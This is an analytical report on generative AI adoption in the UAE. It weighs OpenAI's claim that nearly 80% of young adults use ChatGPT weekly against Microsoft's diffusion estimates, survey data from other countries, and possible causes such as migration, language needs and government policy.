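Microsoft's first estimate for the UAE was 59.4%, in Misra, Wang and colleagues' *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). Microsoft (2026) put the figure at 64.0% for the second half of 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 70.1%. The newest release came out on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and gives 73.3% for April to June, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

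| Period | UAE | World |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 18.8% |

These are percentages of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Misra and colleagues listed 19 products, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's own Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. They set no minimum amount of use, so one visit appears to be enough.

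Some news reports described Microsoft's measure as much stricter than it is. Ata, in *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace*, said 59.4% of working-age people use AI tools daily, but Microsoft's definition doesn't require daily use or use at work.

OpenAI's measure is narrower than Microsoft's because it covers only ChatGPT and only one week. If both companies measured perfectly, Microsoft's count would include every young adult in OpenAI's.

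### From Windows computers to a whole population

Microsoft doesn't observe most of the people it describes. Its researchers start with telemetry from Windows computers and tablets, which shows how many users visited the AI sites on their list, and scale up from there:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a computer × a factor for phones

To get the first number, Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with under 90 minutes of use in a month, which seems to mean use of the computer or browser in general, not of AI. They do this because someone who rarely uses a Windows computer may do most things on another device, and would be wrongly counted as not using AI. But the filter also removes people who aren't online much, so it probably raises the estimate a little.

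Many people refuse to send Microsoft diagnostic data. Where the consent rate is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's result with the global one. For example, if a country had half the average consent rate and a raw result of 60%, and the global result was 15%, the country's adjusted result would be 37.5%. Because the UAE's result is far above the global one, this adjustment can only lower its estimate.

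To get the second number, Microsoft has to estimate how many people have a computer. It counts the Windows devices active in a country each month and divides by Windows's share of the computer and tablet market. For example, if a country has 4 million active Windows devices and Windows has 80% of the market, there are about 5 million devices in all. If the country has 10 million working-age residents, that is 0.5 devices per working-age resident.

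The researchers rescale that ratio because it can exceed one in rich countries. The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and the country at the 90th percentile gets 1. They treat a country that scores 1 as if every working-age resident had a computer.

Misra and colleagues estimate AI use on phones last. They take each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics company, and assume that AI use follows the same ratio. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. They then add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract the share of people who use AI on both.

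Microsoft also mentions an adjustment for internet access, but it makes no difference in the UAE. The paper gives 59.45% both for the whole working-age population and for those who are online.

### How wrong could Microsoft be?

Microsoft publishes no margin of error for these estimates. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it wrote that "No single metric is perfect" but called this one the strongest available for comparing countries. In the methods paper, Misra and colleagues acknowledged a bias toward desktop computers and toward the kind of people who use Microsoft's products, and wrote that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the estimates only partly capture use on Apple devices.

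They also expected a slight overestimate because of how they subtract people who use AI on both a computer and a phone. They assume that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. In practice, the same people tend to do both.

The overestimate may be more than slight where use is high. Suppose 48% of working-age residents use AI on a computer and 48% use it on a phone. If the habits are independent, 23% do both, and the total is 48 + 48 − 23 = 73%, the same as the UAE's latest figure. But if three quarters of the computer users also use AI on their phones, 36% do both, and the total is 60%. The 48% is made up because Microsoft hasn't published the UAE's desktop and mobile shares separately. Still, an error of ten points or more from this step alone is quite possible.

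The larger problem for the UAE is probably that Microsoft divides the number of computers by the number of people. An accountant with a laptop at work and another at home adds two devices, and a construction labourer with only a phone adds none, so on average they have one each. The method would then apply the accountant's AI habits to both. This could matter a great deal in the UAE, where manual workers may be 44% of working-age residents. It matters less in most rich countries, because most workers there have some use for a computer.

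Qatar also depends heavily on foreign labourers, but Microsoft's estimate for it is only 43.5%. If multiple laptops per office worker were the main reason for the UAE's result, Qatar's should be closer to it. So the UAE's lead over Qatar probably reflects some real difference in use, even if Microsoft's estimates are too high for both countries.

An outdated population figure could also inflate both Microsoft's estimate and OpenAI's. Microsoft takes its working-age population figures mainly from the World Bank, which publishes them with a delay. The delay does not affect Microsoft's estimate if the UAE already has the maximum score for computers per person.

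Misra and colleagues mostly checked their ranking of countries. They found that their top five also rank high in other indices, such as Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are for AI, and that people in some developing countries with many AI users also search Google for ChatGPT a lot. These checks give some support for ranking the UAE near the top, but they do little to show whether the right number is 73% or 55%.

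Microsoft isn't a neutral party either. It sells Copilot, is a major investor in OpenAI, and has invested in G42, the Abu Dhabi company that signed the November energy agreement. But its researchers published their formula, list of products and results for every country, while OpenAI has published less about its 80% figure.

### Can both figures be true?

Microsoft gives no breakdown by age, but its total limits what OpenAI's figure can imply about the rest of the working-age population. That limit depends on young adults' share of this population. They make up 38.9% of all residents in the UN projection. If people aged 15 to 64 are 84% of residents, as they were in Abu Dhabi in 2024, young adults are about 46% of the working-age population.

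Suppose exactly 80% of young adults use some form of AI. For the total to be 73.3%, use among the remaining working-age residents, those aged 15 to 17 and 35 to 64, must be:

(73.3 − 0.46 × 80) ÷ 0.54 = 68%

The result isn't sensitive to the age share. If young adults were only 40% of the working-age population, it would be 69%.

But 80% is the lowest value that fits OpenAI's figure, because some young adults use only Gemini or another rival, and others use ChatGPT but didn't use it in the week OpenAI counted. The more of these people there are, the lower use must be among everyone else. The table includes the first quarter for comparison.

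| Young adults who use any AI | Others, if the total is 70.1% (first quarter) | Others, if the total is 73.3% (second quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 90% | 53% | 59% |
| 100% | 45% | 51% |

None of these results is absurd. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, use was about ten points lower in the older age group than in the younger one. If use kept falling with age at that rate, from an average of 80% among young adults, it would be near 70% at ages 35 to 44, 60% at 45 to 54 and 50% at 55 to 64. More than half of the UAE's residents aged 35 to 64 are under 45, so the average for ages 35 to 64 would be in the mid-60s, in line with the first two rows.

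So the two figures can both be true, but this is a weak test, because a wide range of other claims would also pass it, including 65% or 90% of young adults. Even if Microsoft's total is too high and the true one is 60%, an 80% rate among young adults would leave 43% for everyone else, which is still believable. OpenAI's figure would be arithmetically impossible only if the total were below 37%, half of what Microsoft reports.

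Manual workers are a more serious difficulty, and Microsoft's estimate doesn't resolve it. If they make up 44% of working-age residents, at least 39% of them must use AI for Microsoft's total of 73.3% to be right, even if every other resident uses it. If 90% of the others use it, 52% of manual workers must too. For OpenAI's figure to be right, at least 55% of young manual workers, and more plausibly two thirds, must use ChatGPT every week.

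The two figures support each other if the reader already believes that half the country's labourers use AI. Microsoft extrapolated its figure from people with Windows computers, so a reader who doubts that so many labourers use AI has reason to doubt both figures.

### The gap between them has closed quickly

The trend is harder to reconcile than the levels. In November 2025, OpenAI's figures implied that about 53% of young adults used ChatGPT weekly. That was 11 points below Microsoft's estimate that 64.0% of all working-age residents used some AI in the second half of that year. A year later, OpenAI's figure is nearly 80%, about 6 points above Microsoft's most recent estimate.

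The difference in dates explains part of the gap. Microsoft's estimate rose by 3.2 points between the first and second quarters of 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, it would be close to 80% by the last quarter, when Solaimani spoke. That would close the gap but not reverse it.

The growth that OpenAI reports could fit within the growth in Microsoft's estimate, although it would leave little for people over 34. If young adults are 46% of the working-age population, a rise of 27 points among them adds about 12 points to use in that whole group. Microsoft's estimate rose by 9.3 points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, whose midpoints are about seven and a half months apart. At that rate, it would rise by 15 points in a year.

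For the figure to be right, a larger share of young AI users would have to use ChatGPT in a given week. If 70% of young adults used some AI product in late 2025, about three quarters of those users used ChatGPT in a given week (53 ÷ 70). If 90% use some AI product now, about nine in ten of those users must use ChatGPT in a given week (80 ÷ 90). Occasional users would have to become regular ones, and hardly any could use a rival instead.

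ChatGPT's dominance makes that more plausible than it sounds. It had 77% of the traffic to the 60 most popular AI tools in April 2025, according to a World Bank working paper on who uses generative AI. Its share of users would be higher than its share of traffic if many people use it alongside other tools. But the traffic figure is more than a year and a half old and covers the whole world.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed how it counts. Microsoft's series can't rule that out, but it suggests that AI use in the UAE grew steadily through 2026. At least some of OpenAI's reported rise is therefore likely to be real.

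### Figures that only look independent

Several other numbers in circulation come from Microsoft. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes Microsoft's estimates with minor processing and cites the company as the source.

The origin of a figure attributed to Stanford University is less obvious. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put adoption above 54% in the UAE and 61% in Singapore. The accompanying text puts most rich countries between 25% and 45%, with the United States and Denmark lower than their wealth would predict. Misra and colleagues made the same observations in very similar words.

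The Singapore figure also matches Microsoft's estimate of 60.9% for the second half of 2025. Microsoft's UAE estimate for that period was 64.0%, so the 54% may be a slip for 64%. Either way, these figures are probably not a second measurement, and counting them as one would overstate the evidence.

### Measures of activity

The World Bank has a separate measure of ChatGPT use, relative to the number of internet users. Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, reported that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) placed the UAE in the top ten on this measure. Middle East AI News' *World Bank report refers to UAE’s AI progress* puts it in the top 20. One of the two is probably mistaken, because although both could be true, a reporter who knew the UAE was in the top ten would have little reason to write 20.

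The exact rank hardly matters for this purpose. An earlier World Bank ranking divided traffic to ChatGPT's website by the number of internet users, and the 2026 ranking probably does something similar. Misra and colleagues noted that the earlier version put Brunei, Suriname, and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, which they attributed to a few heavy users or the difficulty of measuring traffic in very small populations.

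Traffic can also grow much faster than the number of users. According to the World Bank working paper, ChatGPT's traffic rose by 113% in a year because the number of users rose by 42% and visits per user rose by 50%.

The World Bank doesn't sell a chatbot, so its ranking is the most disinterested evidence here. It supports the idea that people in the UAE use ChatGPT a lot, but it can't confirm the 80% figure, because a country could also rank high if 50% of its young adults used ChatGPT heavily.

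Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also publishes a per-capita index. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. If the UAE had 0.2% of the world's working-age people and 0.5% of Claude use, it would score 2.5. Like OpenAI's messages per capita, the score measures the amount of use, not the number of users. The index covers only Claude, so even a very high score would be almost no evidence of how many people use ChatGPT.

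| Publisher | What it measures | Product | Period | Sells AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People aged 18 to 34, counted as accounts | ChatGPT | One week | Yes |
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64, estimated mainly from computers | 19 AI products | A quarter or half a year | Yes |
| World Bank | Activity per internet user, probably website traffic | ChatGPT | Uncertain | No |
| Anthropic | Activity relative to working-age population | Claude | Short samples | Yes |

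Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, has also published an index, in which the UAE came third with 56%. It is unclear whom the 56% covers, how often they use AI, or whether there is a separate figure for ChatGPT. The 56% could easily fit with Microsoft's number if it is a share of all residents, because children and old people would lower the percentage, but the two differ widely if it is a share of adults.

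### What a direct test would need

A survey could test OpenAI's figure independently of OpenAI's records by asking a random sample of UAE residents aged 18 to 34 whether they had used ChatGPT in the past seven days. A question about using "AI" could also count people who had only used Gemini or a feature in their phone's camera. Asking whether they had ever used ChatGPT would count people who tried it once in 2023.

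Sample size isn't the main obstacle to checking the figure. A survey the size of the one published in November 2026, which had more than 5,000 respondents living in the UAE, would include about 1,950 young adults if its respondents matched the population by age. In a random sample of 1,950, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Recruiting a representative sample is much harder. Many surveys recruit respondents online, often in English and Arabic, so they tend to miss labourers who speak mainly Hindi, Bengali or Urdu and live in company housing. If only 30% of young manual workers but 90% of other young adults used ChatGPT weekly, the figure for the whole age group would be 64%. A survey that reached no manual workers would give a figure of 90%.

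## How does the UAE compare with other countries?

The closest match to Solaimani's figure is OpenAI's claim about Germany, which is higher. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that nearly every young adult there used ChatGPT weekly and that use had grown almost fivefold in a year. Its figures for the UAE two months earlier implied weekly use by about 53% of people aged 18 to 34. Taken at face value, OpenAI's statements put Germany far ahead of the UAE at the start of 2026.

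OpenAI gave no age range or percentage for Germany, and its claim about the country is hard to believe. Independent measurements in the United States and Britain from about the same time found that around 60% of young people used ChatGPT. Young Germans may use it more, but a 35-point gap would be strange between such similar countries. If the German claim is the result of double counting rather than loose wording, the UAE figure is probably too high as well.

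### Shares of messages in India and Kazakhstan

Some of OpenAI's similar-looking figures for other countries measure something different from the UAE figure. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 34 sent around 80% of consumer messages in India. Solaimani's statement has the same percentage and age range, but it is about the share of young adults who use ChatGPT, not their share of messages. ChatGPT had only about 100 million weekly users in India at the time, and roughly 400 million Indians are aged 18 to 34. Even if every user had been in that age group, only about 25% of young adults would have used ChatGPT each week.

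Kazakhstan is a more extreme case. Rachel Brown of OpenAI told an audience there that people aged 18 to 24 account for around 70% of ChatGPT usage in the country, according to Nazarbayev University's *Kazakhstan Ranks Among the World’s Top 30 Countries in Per-Capita ChatGPT Usage*. "Usage" probably means messages. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, put the same age group's share at 30.6% worldwide in September 2026.

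Kazakhstan has roughly 2 million people aged 18 to 24. If the country had 1 million weekly ChatGPT users and 70% of them were that age, 35% of the age group would use it every week. With 400,000 weekly users, 14% would. Brown's figure fits either case. That figure would also fall if more parents and grandparents started using ChatGPT, even if students used it exactly as before. If young people make up a very high share of users, that may mostly mean that older people hardly use the product.

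### Surveys in the United States and Britain

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives the sample size as 5,119. Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents aged 18 to 29 said they ever use ChatGPT.

Anyone who uses ChatGPT weekly should also say they have used it, so weekly use among Americans in their twenties was probably no higher than 61%. Pew found that 55% of people aged 30 to 49 had ever used it. If the share is the same for people aged 30 to 34, the upper limit on weekly use for ages 18 to 34 is about 59%.

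Actual weekly use was probably well below the limit. Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) reports that 66% of people aged 18 to 29 in the same survey said they ever use any AI chatbot, but Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that only 31% used one daily. Weekly use of any chatbot must therefore be between 31% and 66%.

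American growth also seems to have slowed. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who use ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2023 to 43%, then 58%, then 61% in 2026. Part of the slowdown may come from a change in the question. Until 2025 Pew Research Center asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", so people who had tried it once and given up would answer yes. In 2026 it asked about several chatbots and reported how many people "ever use" each. Still, use among young Americans would have had to grow much faster to reach 80% by November.

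In Britain, nearly six in ten people in both the 15 to 17 and 18 to 24 age groups use ChatGPT, according to Ipsos' *How deep is the UK’s generative AI divide?* (February 2026). Among everyone online, 33% use it. The figures come from Ipsos iris, which measures online audiences. The period they cover is unclear, but such services usually count monthly users.

Ipsos's total offers a rare way to check OpenAI's count. If about 54 million people aged 15 and over are online in Britain, Ipsos's 33% is about 18 million people. OpenAI's January report gives more than 20 million ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom, at least a tenth more. Duplicate accounts or different dates or periods could explain the gap. The check combines all ages, so it can't show whether OpenAI places too many people in the youngest groups.

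British surveys about AI in general give much higher numbers. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, found that 59% of adults had used some form of generative AI in the previous three months, with use most common at ages 16 to 44. That is nearly twice Ipsos's 33%, though much of the difference probably comes from DSIT counting more products over a longer period. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), which covers research on people's media habits by the communications regulator Ofcom, also reported "rapid adoption of AI tools".

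The table includes only figures for young people that measure reach. It starts with OpenAI's figures, followed by those from other organisations.

| Country | Age range | Reach | Period of use | Product | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 18 to 34 | Nearly 80% | One week | ChatGPT | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| UAE | 18 to 24 | Around 60% | One week | ChatGPT | November 2025 | OpenAI |
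| UAE | 25 to 34 | Half | One week | ChatGPT | November 2025 | OpenAI |
| Germany | "Young adult" | Nearly all | One week | ChatGPT | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| United States | 18 to 29 | 61% | Ever use | ChatGPT | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| United States | 18 to 29 | 31% | Daily | Any chatbot | February 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| Britain | 18 to 24 | Nearly 60% | Probably one month | ChatGPT | February 2026 | Ipsos |

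The American and British figures are much closer to the UAE's 2025 figures than to its 2026 figure. In November 2025, weekly use among young adults in the UAE may have been only slightly higher than in the United States. Most of the UAE's apparent lead therefore depends on the 27-point rise that OpenAI has reported since then.

### Whole populations

OpenAI has published user totals for more countries than it has figures for young people. The totals below come from its January 2026 report. Each percentage is a country's total divided by its rounded population, except Argentina's, which comes from OpenAI.

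| Country | ChatGPT users | Period of use | Share of all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | More than 25 million | One month | About 48% |
| UAE | More than 3.5 million | Not stated | About 29% |
| United Kingdom | More than 20 million | Not stated | About 29% |
| Argentina | Not stated | One week | Nearly 20% |
| Ireland | More than 1 million | One week | About 19% |
| Italy | Over 6 million | Not stated | About 10% |

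South Korea stands out because nearly half of all its residents, including small children and pensioners, used ChatGPT in a single month. If young Koreans use it more than their elders, as young people do in the American and British data, the share among them must be higher. It would not be surprising if 80% of South Koreans aged 18 to 34 used it monthly, although weekly use would be lower.

The UAE, by contrast, was level with the United Kingdom, which is surprising because young adults make up 39% of the UAE's population and few people there are old. The UAE figure may have been out of date when OpenAI published it. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its UAE user base had tripled in a year, and at that rate even a four-month-old count would be far too low.

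However, figures from a separate source imply a similar total. The Citizen's *Kenya ranked the world's top user of ChatGPT* reports the share of internet users aged 16 and over who had used ChatGPT in the past month, according to DataReportal, which compiles digital statistics. Kenya came first with 42.1%, followed by the UAE with 42% and Israel with 41.4%. The numbers probably come from an online survey in 2025. Nearly every adult in the UAE is online, so 42% would be about 4 million people. Many Kenyans are not online, so the share of the whole population using ChatGPT would be much lower in Kenya than in the UAE.

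These totals are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's estimate that 64.0% of the UAE's working-age residents used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. That would be about 6.5 million people, compared with 3.5 to 4 million ChatGPT users. People who use only a rival such as Gemini are unlikely to account for the whole difference. Microsoft's estimate for Britain in the same period may also be too low, since at 38.9% it was 20 points below the government survey. If Microsoft overestimates the UAE and underestimates Britain, the true gap between them is much smaller than 25 points.

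### Singapore and the Netherlands

In the same January report, OpenAI wrote that smaller high-income countries "like Singapore and the Netherlands" lead in population penetration, its term for the share of a population that uses ChatGPT. It compared the 70 or so countries with the most users but gave no percentages for these two. OpenAI didn't name the UAE, which is also a small, high-income country.

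The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was comparing whole populations. OpenAI's percentages imply that the UAE had about 2.3 million weekly users aged 18 to 34 in late 2025. If the total of 3.5 million users is also a weekly figure, the other 1.2 million were about 16% of all other residents. Another country could have a higher overall share of users than the UAE without unusually high use among young adults. For example, if a fifth of a country's residents are aged 18 to 34, and 60% of them and 30% of everyone else use ChatGPT, then 36% of all its residents use it, compared with 29% in the UAE.

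Solaimani also spoke ten months after the January report. If his figure is right, young adults who use ChatGPT weekly now make up 31% of all UAE residents, and adding older users might put the country level with Singapore or above it. OpenAI may also have considered the UAE a leader without listing it, since the word "like" introduces examples.

The 80% figure could also be wrong, but the statement about Singapore and the Netherlands is weak evidence of that, since the other explanations are enough to account for it. The January total is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI reported "more than 3.5 million" UAE users of all ages that month, while 80% of young adults would be about 3.75 million weekly users aged 18 to 34 alone. Growth that fast is possible, and the January total may have been somewhat above 3.5 million. But if young adults are still two thirds of users, the total must have risen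 to about 5.7 million in ten months.

### The messages-per-capita ranking

OpenAI regularly ranks countries by messages per capita, leaving out those with too little data and those where it doesn't operate. The ranking for the second quarter of 2026, which OpenAI reported in August, covered 144 countries and compared them with the previous quarter.

The UAE's rank in the 2026 releases is uncertain. OpenAI puts the ranks on a map and in data files, and its articles focus on the countries that moved up fastest. In the first quarter, these included the Dominican Republic, which rose from 53rd to 44th, and Japan, from 43rd to 35th, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most.

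The UAE is not among the fastest risers on the first-quarter list, but that is weak evidence about where it ranks. The smallest rise on the list was Austria's, four places from 15th to 11th, and a country already in the top four couldn't have climbed that far however quickly its use was growing.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart countries are. The country in tenth place might send almost as many messages per person as the one in fifth, or only half as many. And a country can rise in the ranking while its use falls, if use in the countries above it falls further.

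A country can apparently rank high mainly because its students use ChatGPT heavily, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a large share of its people use it. Kazakhstan is in the top 30, according to Nazarbayev University, although people aged 18 to 24 account for most of its use. If they are a tenth of the population and send 70% of the messages, they send on average 21 times as many messages per person as everyone else.

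The UAE has some advantages in a ranking of this kind. It has few old people, who tend to send fewer messages, and visitors add to its messages but not to its population. If OpenAI still divides by 2023 population figures, it also overstates messages per capita by about 13% for the UAE, but not for countries with stable populations.

### How high the UAE probably stands

Young adults in the UAE very likely use ChatGPT more than those in the United States or Britain. OpenAI's total for Britain was at least a tenth higher than Ipsos's. If its UAE figure is a tenth too high, the true share is about 72%, still well above the upper limit of 59% for Americans aged 18 to 34. The two shares would be equal only if OpenAI had overstated the UAE figure by more than a third. The American figure is nine months older, so the current gap is somewhat smaller, but Pew's trend gives little reason to think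 that young Americans have caught up.

It is much less certain that the UAE leads the world. Among the totals that OpenAI published in January, South Korea's is the highest as a share of residents, but it has no age breakdown. Singapore and the Netherlands led in whole-population use that month. Taken literally, the German claim means that no other country could be ahead of Germany. DataReportal's figures put the UAE less than a point from Kenya and Israel, and that difference between surveys is too small to rank them.

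The UAE seems likely to be among the top ten countries for weekly ChatGPT use by young adults. The main evidence is that it ranks near the top in both Microsoft's and DataReportal's figures, which come from different methods. It could rank first, but confirming that would require OpenAI to publish the share of each age group using ChatGPT in the leading countries, counted in the same week and by the same rules.

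## Why is use so high in the UAE?

Several causes probably explain ChatGPT's popularity in the UAE, and the evidence doesn't show how much each one contributes. Nearly everyone in the country is online, and most adults are migrants who came for work. Both conditions favor high use, but Qatar shares them and seems to use AI much less. Microsoft and the UAE press mostly credit government policy, which may well have helped, but other countries with national AI strategies have far lower use.

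Microsoft's estimates are the best data for comparing countries, although they are only a rough guide to ChatGPT use among young adults. The UAE leads most other countries by much more than ten points, so it would still be ahead of them if its estimate were ten points too high.

### Who lives there

Solaimani's figure covers only people aged 18 to 34, so a young population can't explain it, although countries with many young people usually have many ChatGPT users. Within that range, the UAE's young adults tend to be older, and OpenAI's 2025 figures were lower for people aged 25 to 34 than for those aged 18 to 24.

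Migration is a more likely explanation. Most foreign adults can live in the UAE only if they, or a relative, have a job there, so the country has few retired or long-term unemployed people. People with jobs have more reason to use a chatbot, at least if their work involves writing or calculation. People who move abroad for work may also be quicker to try new tools, though that is a guess.

Migrants in the UAE must use AI far more than people in their home countries if Microsoft's estimates are even roughly right. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put use at 20.1% in the Philippines, 17.6% in India, 14.8% in Egypt, 11.4% in Pakistan and 7.8% in Bangladesh. If migrants used AI at their home countries' rates, the UAE's total would be nearer 20% than 70%. Internet access explains part of the difference, since many people in South Asia aren't online and nearly everyone in the UAE is. The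 rest must come from which people migrate, what happens after they arrive, or errors in the estimates.

Moving to the UAE can change the languages a person needs. An Indian supervisor in Dubai may have to write in English to an Egyptian client and give instructions to workers from Nepal, and ChatGPT can help with both. Better performance in local languages seems to raise use. In Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the clearest case is South Korea, where use surged after OpenAI's models improved in Korean. On a test based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

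Models have also improved in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, which many UAE residents speak. But improvements in Hindi should raise use in India too, and India gained only 1.9 points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6.1 in the UAE. Language can explain the difference only if people in a mixed workforce need more help with it than people in their home countries do. That is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it.

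The UAE also attracts AI specialists, but far too few to affect a percentage of more than 4 million young adults. Ata, citing the World Bank's 2026 report, wrote that the UAE's net gain of specialists in 2025 was among the largest in the world relative to its number of LinkedIn members, partly because of long-term residence permits. Saudi Arabia is also among the leaders on that measure, but its AI use is less than half the UAE's.

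### Internet access and income

Almost everyone in the UAE has the internet connection and device needed to use ChatGPT. In the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, 90.1% of people have internet access and 27.5% use AI, compared with 65.7% and 15.4% in the Global South.

Internet access can't explain why AI use is so much higher in the UAE than in neighbouring countries. Nearly everyone is also online in Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft puts AI use at 29.4%, and in Kuwait, where it is 21.1%, about a third of the UAE's rate.

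Income doesn't explain the differences well either. Jordan is much poorer than Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, but its estimate is 29.7%, slightly above Saudi Arabia's and well above Kuwait's. Americans are richer on average than UAE residents but use AI less than half as much. ChatGPT's free plan is probably one reason income matters so little, since a single free message makes someone a weekly user. Income may have more effect on how heavily people use ChatGPT. The Plus plan costs $20 a month, or around 72 dirhams, which a bank manager can afford much more easily than a cleaner.

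### Government policy

The UAE appointed Omar Al Olama as its first minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That year it also launched a national AI strategy covering nine priority sectors. It later created special visas for AI specialists and set up "sandboxes", which let companies test new technology under supervision. In April 2026 the cabinet announced a plan to use AI agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage*.

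Microsoft argues that these policies raised use by making AI familiar. It says the government had been using AI in public services and talking about it for about five years when chatbots arrived, so residents were ready to trust them. This could be true, and the order of events fits.

The effect may not have been large. The population has grown by nearly 30% since 2020, mostly through migration, so many residents weren't in the country for most of the years in which AI was supposedly becoming familiar. The AI of 2017 was also very different from a chatbot. A resident whose visa application went through an automated check may not have known that AI was involved, and wouldn't have learned how to write a prompt.

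Some newer services can also help people who don't open ChatGPT themselves. WAM reported that Abu Dhabi's pilot with OpenAI helps officials check food import applications against the rules, and that officials still make the final decisions. Importers may get quicker answers as a result.

AI teaching in schools started too recently to explain much of the high use among young adults. The UAE made AI a subject in government schools, from kindergarten to the final year, in the 2025–26 school year. Students who have taken it and are now 18 or older come from little more than one year group, or roughly 2% of young adults. The true share is lower because most foreign children attend private schools. The subject could have a larger effect by 2030.

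Government policy may have increased use mainly by signalling approval of AI. The UAE restricts some internet calling services, so residents are used to popular apps not working properly. But the government has allowed ChatGPT and repeatedly praised AI, so employers and workers have little reason to worry that using ChatGPT will get them into trouble. Many other governments also allow ChatGPT, so permission alone doesn't explain why use is so high in the UAE.

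### Stargate UAE and ChatGPT "nationwide"

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, in May 2025. The plan is to build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* added that the UAE would become the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people across the country access to OpenAI's technology.

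Anyone in the UAE could already use ChatGPT on a free or paid plan, as Khaleej Times (2025) pointed out at the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what "enable" would add. Middle East AI News' *Emirates partners with OpenAI for enterprise AI deployment* interpreted it as a promise to offer ChatGPT as a national cloud service, which is a reasonable guess.

OpenAI's later steps in the UAE were mostly for institutions. It let business customers store their data in the country, and later let them run its models on processors there. It also signed contracts with companies and with Abu Dhabi's government. These changes matter to a bank that has to keep customer records in the country, but residents could already use the same ChatGPT before them.

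The timing is also weak evidence that Stargate increased use. OpenAI's user base in the UAE tripled in the year to November 2025, a period that includes the Stargate announcement, but ChatGPT grew almost as fast worldwide, even though most countries had no Stargate project. According to Middle East AI News, it went from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to more than 800 million by November 2025, or about 2.7 times as many.

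But OpenAI's figures imply that the number of young weekly users in the UAE rose by around 60% over the following year, while the worldwide total rose by at least a quarter, from 800 million to more than 1 billion. If something specific to the UAE raised use, it may have done so in 2026. A change in how OpenAI counts its users could also produce this pattern.

### Was ChatGPT Plus free for all residents?

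Shortly after the Stargate announcement, news outlets around the world wrongly reported that every UAE resident would get ChatGPT Plus for free. 10 Play, for example, ran the headline "UAE Makes ChatGPT Plus Subscription Free For All Residents".

Khaleej Times found that none of the reports cited a direct source, and that the story seemed to come from OpenAI's sentence about enabling ChatGPT nationwide, which doesn't mention Plus or a price. The newspaper also asked ChatGPT and got the reply that OpenAI hadn't confirmed the offer and that Plus was still a paid service.

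Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) rejected the claim on 28 May, and heise online's *ChatGPT Plus for everyone* called it an apparent hoax. "Hoax" may be too strong, since a careless reading of the press release could explain the error.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a "world's first" partnership with Malta to offer Plus to all the country's citizens. Those who complete a course on AI get the plan free for one year. OpenAI could hardly have called this a first if the UAE had been giving Plus to everyone since 2025. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements in the UAE are with companies and government bodies, and there is no sign that any of them includes free Plus for the public.

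The false story may still have brought in some users, because it put ChatGPT in the news and the free plan was easy to try, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

### Deals with employers and universities

OpenAI also works with employers and the government to raise use. In November 2025, Emirates Group agreed to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, and to provide AI training and set up a network of employees who encourage others to use it. OpenAI and the UAE's AI Office also published an Arabic guide to AI for leaders.

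Such deals probably contributed little to the 80% figure, which may not include workplace accounts. Many employees who get access at work were already using ChatGPT. OpenAI's El Hamzawi told Al Bayan that private use creates demand at work, but the deals would add private users only if use at work also led to private use.

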